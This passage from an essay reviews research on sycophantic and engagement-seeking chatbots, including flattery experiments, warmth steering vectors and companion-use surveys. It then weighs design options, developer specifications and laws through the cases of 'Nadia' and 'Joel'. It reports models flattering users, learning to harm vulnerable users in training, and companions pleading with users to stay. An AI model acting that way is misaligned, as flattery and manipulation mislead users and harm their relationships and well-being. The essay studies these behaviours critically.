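The results depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users. The background descriptions may have made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise, and the researchers accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The simulation still shows that a developer can train a model to harm a few users without intending to and without seeing the harm in the average rating.

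### Being told you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what flattery does to real people, which neither the GPT-4o episode nor the simulation measured. They first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

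In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

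| Outcome | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the flattering version in all three experiments, and it left them more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

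The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI, but the flattery affected their judgement about as much either way. It may have done so because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of each difference may therefore come from people yielding to the second version's condemnation. The study had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

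Another weakness of the experiment with real conflicts is that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes, and nobody established who was at fault. If Nadia had told her sister weeks earlier that she couldn't come to the dinner, a chatbot that talked her into apologising would not have helped her. In the imagined disputes, there was an outside judgement that the person was wrong, but participants had no relationship to lose. All three experiments also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone's friendship suffered.

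### A month with a warmer chatbot

People might tire of a flattering or affectionate chatbot after a few weeks, which would partly correct the problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. These participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

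The team varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included joking, expressing emotions, claiming lived experience and showing an interest in the user as a friend might. The team multiplied the vector by a number, λ, that ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At 0, the model behaved as usual.

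After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions. They never found the warm versions clearly more helpful. But people who used the warm versions reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even though they felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

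Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking, the pattern that Berridge described in addiction. The evidence that wanting grew is only suggestive. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad to lose something is not quite the same as craving it. The conversations also followed a fixed timetable, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would have chosen to open the app.

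Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. That figure includes people who used the cold versions, so a better measure of warmth's effect is the number of extra cases it produced, about one for every 23 people. The researchers found one extra case for every 11 people when they compared those who discussed personal matters with a warm version to those who discussed politics with a cold one.

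After four weeks, warmth had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, and no clear effect on social health. Warm versions slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped people, since the emotional group did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

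People found a moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Gull chicks likewise pecked most at rods of medium thickness. A developer who trained for appeal would therefore have no reason to raise λ above 0.5, but would still reach the level at which attachment was strongest. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3. Developers usually collect ratings on single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so those ratings will overestimate how much people will like it after a month.

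### Companions and loneliness

Real companion users pick their own chatbots, and many keep them for years. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Overall, people who used chatbots more intensely had higher well-being. However, the 12% who said companionship was their main purpose had lower well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensely for other reasons.

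The finding about self-disclosure attracted the most attention. Among people who used chatbots mainly for something other than companionship, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being (0.08 for each standard step in disclosure). Among those who used them mainly for companionship, people who disclosed more had lower well-being (−0.30 per step), a difference of 0.38 between the groups. But the companionship group contained only about 130 people, and the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers identified companionship from how participants described their chatbots. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), which quotes Zhang comparing AI companionship to a snack or even junk food, puts the finding too broadly when it says that the usual rule that confiding in others does people good "inverts" when the confidant is an AI companion.

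Each step up in intensity of use went with 0.30 higher well-being among other users, but among companionship users the figure was 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero. Heavy companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show cause and effect. The most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, so unhappiness may well have led people to confide. The well-being score also included questions about loneliness and social support, so someone who turned to a chatbot because she was lonely would have scored lower even before using it. Confiding in a chatbot may still have some effect on well-being. According to Stanford Report (2026), the researchers suspect that it helps less because a chatbot cannot share anything personal in return.

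Randomised trials are better at separating cause from effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to make them feel more connected, but that expectation is less likely to explain a difference that outlasted the break.

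Since 84% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity, flattery probably isn't the explanation either. During the break, some asked other people for help they would normally have got from a chatbot. An assistant may make people lonelier just by being good enough that they no longer need to ask a colleague.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-term students spent two weeks either texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a very supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely. The companion did no better or worse than the journal.

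### What users gain

Many users say chatbots help them, and some experiments support this. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. This is hard to reconcile with Li's result, unless the relief is real but brief, like the improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured. In that case, a study that surveys people right after a conversation would find a benefit that a study lasting several weeks would miss.

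Averages may also hide large differences between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same systems intensify a user's existing emotional state, with good results for some and bad for others. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) found more expressions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in users' language, but its 18 interviewees also described feeling emotionally supported and using the chatbot to practise for social situations.

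Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies to examine whether terms such as "attachment" and "addiction" are justified. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the studies prove neither. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to the other party, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a secure base for exploring the world and suffering when separated from them. Behavioural addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life or continuing despite serious harm. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment was sadness at the end of a conversation, which covers only the distress at separation.

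The review is also limited because the team lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct the list of studies. The list includes studies of robots as well as chatbots, and the team doesn't claim it is complete. One of the 12 studies was a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app. About 90% of them said they were lonely, and 90% felt that the chatbot gave them moderate or high social support. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have been lonelier without the chatbot.

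The review is a good reason to stop calling ordinary companion users addicts. It is less relevant to whether chatbots exploit a response, because that can happen without addiction, as when a gull chick pecks at a knitting needle.

### Which preferences are harmful

Of these studies, Cheng's experiments come closest to passing Robertson and Hutto's test for a trap. People rated the flattering chatbot more highly, and in the imagined disputes it moved them further from what outside judges thought was right. But each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between them. Also, becoming more convinced that one was right is only an early sign of harm.

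Zhao's trial provides better evidence of harm because it measured loneliness over several weeks in people who already used ChatGPT by choice. However, these users may have been right to accept slightly more loneliness in return for help with their work, and the trial provides no evidence that an exaggerated cue misled them.

The studies of companion chatbots haven't yet shown people preferring responses that harm them. Zhang's survey can't separate the effects of companionship from the reasons people seek it. In Kirk's trial, people preferred a warm chatbot that gave them no lasting benefit but did them no measurable harm. As with the beetle on the beer bottle, their loss depends on what else they could have been doing. It could be considerable for a student who would otherwise have texted a classmate, but very small for someone with nobody to text.

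As with ultra-processed food, a proper test would combine free choice with random assignment to a frank or a flattering chatbot over several months. The researchers would also need to interview the people users had quarrelled with, who, like Nadia's sister, would know whether the user ever rang to apologise.

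## How a system should treat responses it could exploit

Companies can't wait for a trial of that kind before deciding how their products treat Nadia at half past midnight. They have choices besides playing her the next video or locking her out. The table lists six options, starting with the least intrusive.

| Option | In Nadia's video app |
|---|---|
| Serve the response | Play whatever she is most likely to watch |
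| Decline to amplify it | Rank videos without giving credit for how hard they are to put down |
| Ask when the cue is absent | Ask her at breakfast what she wants from the app at night |
| Keep limits she set earlier | Close at eleven because she asked it to |
| Warn or add friction | Show how long she has watched, or pause for ten seconds between videos |
| Refuse | Close at midnight whatever she wants |

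The order is approximate. A lock may disrupt Nadia's evening more than a ten-second pause chosen by the designer, but she set the lock herself.

A system that aims at revealed preferences will mostly give a viewer what she responds to, since it treats her watching as evidence that she wants to watch. It can also keep the limits she sets, because setting a limit is a choice too. Stated preferences support asking her what she wants and doing what she says, including keeping her limits, but they don't support withholding anything she hasn't asked the system to withhold.

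Reflective preferences favour asking the user questions when the cue is absent and giving her warnings that contain new information. They also favour making the feed less compelling if she wishes she were less drawn to it. Well-being can justify any of the six options, including refusal, depending on how much harm the designer expects. Norms for a video app most clearly support declining to amplify, since people can agree on that as a minimum standard. These norms also count against locking out an adult who has thought about it and said no.

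### Not exploiting and not blocking

Declining to amplify a response the system could exploit has the widest support. One argument for going no further is that a designer has a strong duty not to build a product around a response that doesn't serve the user, but a much weaker duty, if any, to keep the user away from whatever triggers it. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper can move the chocolate away from the till and still sell it.

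Whether a designer should reduce a feed's pull or block the feed depends partly on what happens if the designer is wrong about the user. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reducing the pull has a benefit of 6 for a user whose late scrolling is a mistake, and a harm of 1 for a user who really wants the feed and now has to search for it. Blocking the feed has a benefit of 8 for the first user and a harm of 20 for the second. If the designer is 70% sure that the scrolling is a mistake, the average benefit is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 for reducing the pull and 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4 for blocking. Blocking becomes better only when the designer is more than about 90% sure. A more harmful product would lower that threshold, but a user can usually undo a reduced pull more easily than a block.

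Blocking also requires the designer to know more than changing the reward does. To justify a lock, the designer needs to know that Nadia would be better off asleep, whereas to stop rewarding a feed for being hard to put down, they need to know only what it is rewarded for. The designer is also more responsible for a temptation they created than for one Nadia would have encountered anyway.

The asymmetry is less helpful when the harm is severe. A chatbot that doesn't encourage a user to take drugs, but explains how whenever asked, has not done enough. Developers can also block something while claiming only not to promote it. If an app ranks Nadia's favourite channel so low that she can't find it by typing its name, it has effectively blocked the channel.

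A feed presents a different problem because it has to put something first, and whatever comes first will get more attention. Even showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post constantly, and on X the algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed. Since every ordering has some effect, declining to amplify has to mean ranking posts by something that doesn't rise just because a post has a stronger pull.

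Multiplying viewing time by the chance that the user is satisfied, as Christakopoulou and colleagues did, still rewards videos for holding attention. If a video's makers add cliffhangers that double its viewing time, and users are no more likely to be glad they watched, its score doubles too. Ranking only by the chance of satisfaction would not reward those cliffhangers, but it would rank a good joke as highly as a good film. Adding a cut-off for low satisfaction to the multiplied score, as the same team did, is a reasonable compromise.

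With companion chatbots, the cue may be part of the benefit. Warmth attracts users and is also some of what they come for, so it makes more sense for a designer to consider what the warmth is used for than to remove it. A companion can answer a sad message kindly without telling a user who says goodnight that it will be lonely without him.

### A late-night conversation

Joel talks to a companion chatbot every night from half past ten until about one. At breakfast he tells it he wants to stop at half past eleven, but at midnight he asks to go on.

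By revealed preference, the companion should continue, since he has chosen to continue every night. His breakfast message is also a choice, but it cost him nothing. Paying for a timer he couldn't cancel would be stronger evidence that he wants the limit.

Joel's statements also conflict, and how the system should handle them depends on exactly what he said. "I'd like to stop earlier" expresses a hope, which he can give up at midnight. "I'll ask you to go on, and please say no" is an instruction about the midnight request, so that request shouldn't automatically cancel it. But if something has happened since breakfast, for example if his father went into hospital that afternoon, Joel may have a reason to talk that he couldn't have considered when he set the limit.

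Someone who cares about what Joel wants on reflection will lean towards the breakfast request, but shouldn't treat it as final, because at breakfast he is short of sleep and may feel guilty. It would be better to ask him on a Saturday afternoon, with a record of the past fortnight in front of him. If he then says that those conversations are the best part of his day, there is little reason to stop him.

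Whether stopping is good for Joel depends largely on what he does afterward. If he goes to sleep, stopping at half past eleven gives him an extra hour and a half of sleep, but if he lies awake feeling lonely, he loses some comfort and gains nothing. The trials of companions don't settle this, because Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot produced neither lasting emotional benefit nor measurable harm on average. If Joel is in crisis, the companion should keep talking regardless of the time, while helping him reach a person who can help.

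Advice based on norms depends less on the facts about Joel. The companion should remind him once, without reproach, of what he said at breakfast, and then let him decide. It shouldn't plead with him to stay, save its most interesting question for five to midnight, or message him ten minutes after he leaves. This advice would change if he were fifteen, or if he had asked for a limit he couldn't lift.

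Few defenders of these views, then, would object to one reminder followed by an ordinary conversation on a single night. They disagree more about what to do if the same thing happens ten nights running. By then, someone who aims at well-being may want the companion to insist, while someone who relies on choices will think Joel has answered the question.

A delay would help with this. Joel could tighten his limit immediately but loosen it only from the following day. He could still change his mind, but not for that same night. Britain's gambling regulator already has a similar rule for online betting sites, which must make customers wait at least 24 hours before raising a spending limit. The delay would still be wrong on the night his father was in hospital, so a companion would need an exception for emergencies, and Joel might learn to use it when there was no emergency.

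Joel could also find out whether the limit suits him. Suppose he agrees to a trial in which the app stops at half past eleven on ten randomly chosen nights and lets him continue on ten others. At noon the next day, it asks whether he is glad about how the night ended. If he is glad after eight of the early nights and three of the late ones, he has a good reason to keep the limit. If the figures are four and seven, he should probably drop it. Twenty nights is a small sample, and he may say what he thinks he ought to feel, so it would help to record how long he slept as well.

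### What developers say they do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should serve what people value, within limits set by the company, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. The Spec has five core values, and this faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. The other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

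This is close to aiming at stated preferences, but OpenAI also gives reflection a role. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should consider how a user might respond if they noticed overlooked consequences or had a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" that the user has already made.

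For Joel, this would mean a reminder followed by his own choice. But the passage doesn't quite fit his case, because he told the model what he would want at breakfast, so it doesn't have to predict that. The difficulty is that he gave two instructions. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) had models drop an instruction when a later message with the same authority contradicted it, which would have favoured the midnight request. Mowshowitz found the order of authority essentially unchanged in the new version, so this rule has probably survived. But the new version also has models check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. An example like Joel's would have been more useful than many of the new ones, which Mowshowitz complains have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases.

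OpenAI gives instructions so much weight partly because it worries about its own power. It argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

There are exceptions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI prohibited its models from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people, and neither users nor developers could override the rule. In one example, a user feels lonely tonight. A good reply offers to talk and asks what would help, while a bad one tells the user how special they are and says the model wishes it could hold them. Both replies give the user company, but only the second deliberately strengthens the attachment, so the rule is a clear case of declining to amplify.

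The 2026 revision also drops most of the detailed guidance on style and lets people's preferences determine it. The model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and Newsroom America reports that it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This protects users against the kind of sycophancy that slants answers. It may do less to keep the model from exploiting a preference for warm or long answers, since a model that adapts its style to what people like could increase warmth and length without slanting its answers.

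Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses well-being more explicitly. It asks the company's model, Claude, to attend to what users request, their deeper goals and unstated standards, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term flourishing. It rejects engagement as an aim and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good rather than out of compulsion.

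Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, they may not endorse relying on Claude to write it for them. Claude is also meant to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

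It isn't obvious how Claude should work out what somebody would endorse, or what is in their "genuine interest". Anthropic's answer is to rely on widely shared norms about how to treat people well. People tend to regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, but they also find moralising and paternalism disrespectful. With Joel, these norms would probably lead to the same reminder that OpenAI's rules suggest, though Anthropic seems to leave more room for Claude to raise the pattern after ten nights without being asked.

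Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and the introduction to the web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning. The GPT-4o update showed how a reward signal can pull a model away from what its developer says it wants. These documents also cover only the model's behavior, and much of a companion app lies outside the model. The company that runs the app decides whether Joel gets a notification at eleven o'clock and whether he loses a 90-day streak if he goes to bed.

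### What the law requires

Laws can regulate those parts of a product. In the EU, the Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Nadia can therefore get such a feed, but she has to know it exists and switch to it.

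In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding was not a final decision, and TikTok had the right to reply. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with addictive design more broadly.

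The EU's AI Act covers chatbots as well as feeds. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or social or economic situation. The requirement of significant harm makes the ban narrow. A companion that makes Joel lose an hour's sleep would probably not meet that requirement, even if it begged him to stay.

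American states have passed more specific laws. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Joel talks for two and a half hours, so he would get only the first notice.

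California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other techniques for increasing engagement. Legislators removed this rule against amplifying the response before passing the bill but kept the warnings, although warnings intrude more on the user. Warnings are probably easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a notice appeared but would struggle to prove why a chatbot gave a charming reply.

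New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, goes further by prohibiting platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive" feed without a parent's consent, or notifying them about it between midnight and 6 a.m. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she proposed in September 2025. California passed a similar law in 2024, and the industry group NetChoice challenged it in court. Both states define an addictive feed largely by whether it uses information about the user to select posts, so a personalised feed that helped teenagers stop scrolling could also need a parent's consent.

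### The case against protecting people from themselves

If Joel is what Sugden calls a responsible agent, he accepts both the breakfast request and the midnight one as his own, and an outsider has no reason to treat one as more truly his than the other.

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue more broadly that behavioural economists treat consistency as the standard of good reasoning and departures from it as errors, when people may have good reasons for being inconsistent. Someone may still be working out what he wants, or may set strict goals because he expects to miss them.

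They also doubt that a planner could know enough to help. The planner would need to know what people really want, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, how people differ and what they already do to correct themselves. A companion could easily miss Joel's own correction. If Joel wants to stop at half past twelve and knows he always overruns by an hour, he might tell the companion half past eleven. A companion that enforces that time corrects a bias he has already allowed for, and he loses an hour he wanted. He would probably be less glad after the early nights in the twenty-night trial, but a company that never ran the trial would think it was helping.

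Rizzo and Whitman also warn that mild interventions lead to stronger ones. If a reminder reduces late use by only 5%, its designers are tempted to add a pause, and then a lock. Designers also have their own biases and interests. A company may restrict everyone after seeing a few terrible cases in the news. It may refuse a conversation to protect itself from lawsuits, or describe a feature as good for users when it mainly keeps them away from a competitor.

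Rizzo and Whitman can accept that somebody has to choose the default and still distinguish the default most customers ask for from one meant to improve customers. They would add that in most markets, companies that ignore what customers want lose business. But competition is less reassuring with AI companions, because one may beat a better one just by being harder to leave.

The argument about knowledge is strong against refusing and fairly strong against friction that nobody asked for. It is much weaker against declining to amplify, because a company can stop rewarding its model for keeping Joel awake without knowing his true preferences. Keeping a limit that Joel set isn't obviously paternalistic, since the limit carries out his plan, not the company's. Sugden could still object that the company is siding with one of Joel's plans against another. The delay partly answers this, because Joel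 can choose in advance how hard the limit will be to lift, and can remove it altogether by waiting a day.

Even then, if the company earns more on the nights Joel stays, it has a reason to make the limit hard to find and the emergency exception easy to use. An outside auditor could check for this by comparing the number of taps needed to set the limit with the number needed to get around it, without judging when Joel should go to bed.
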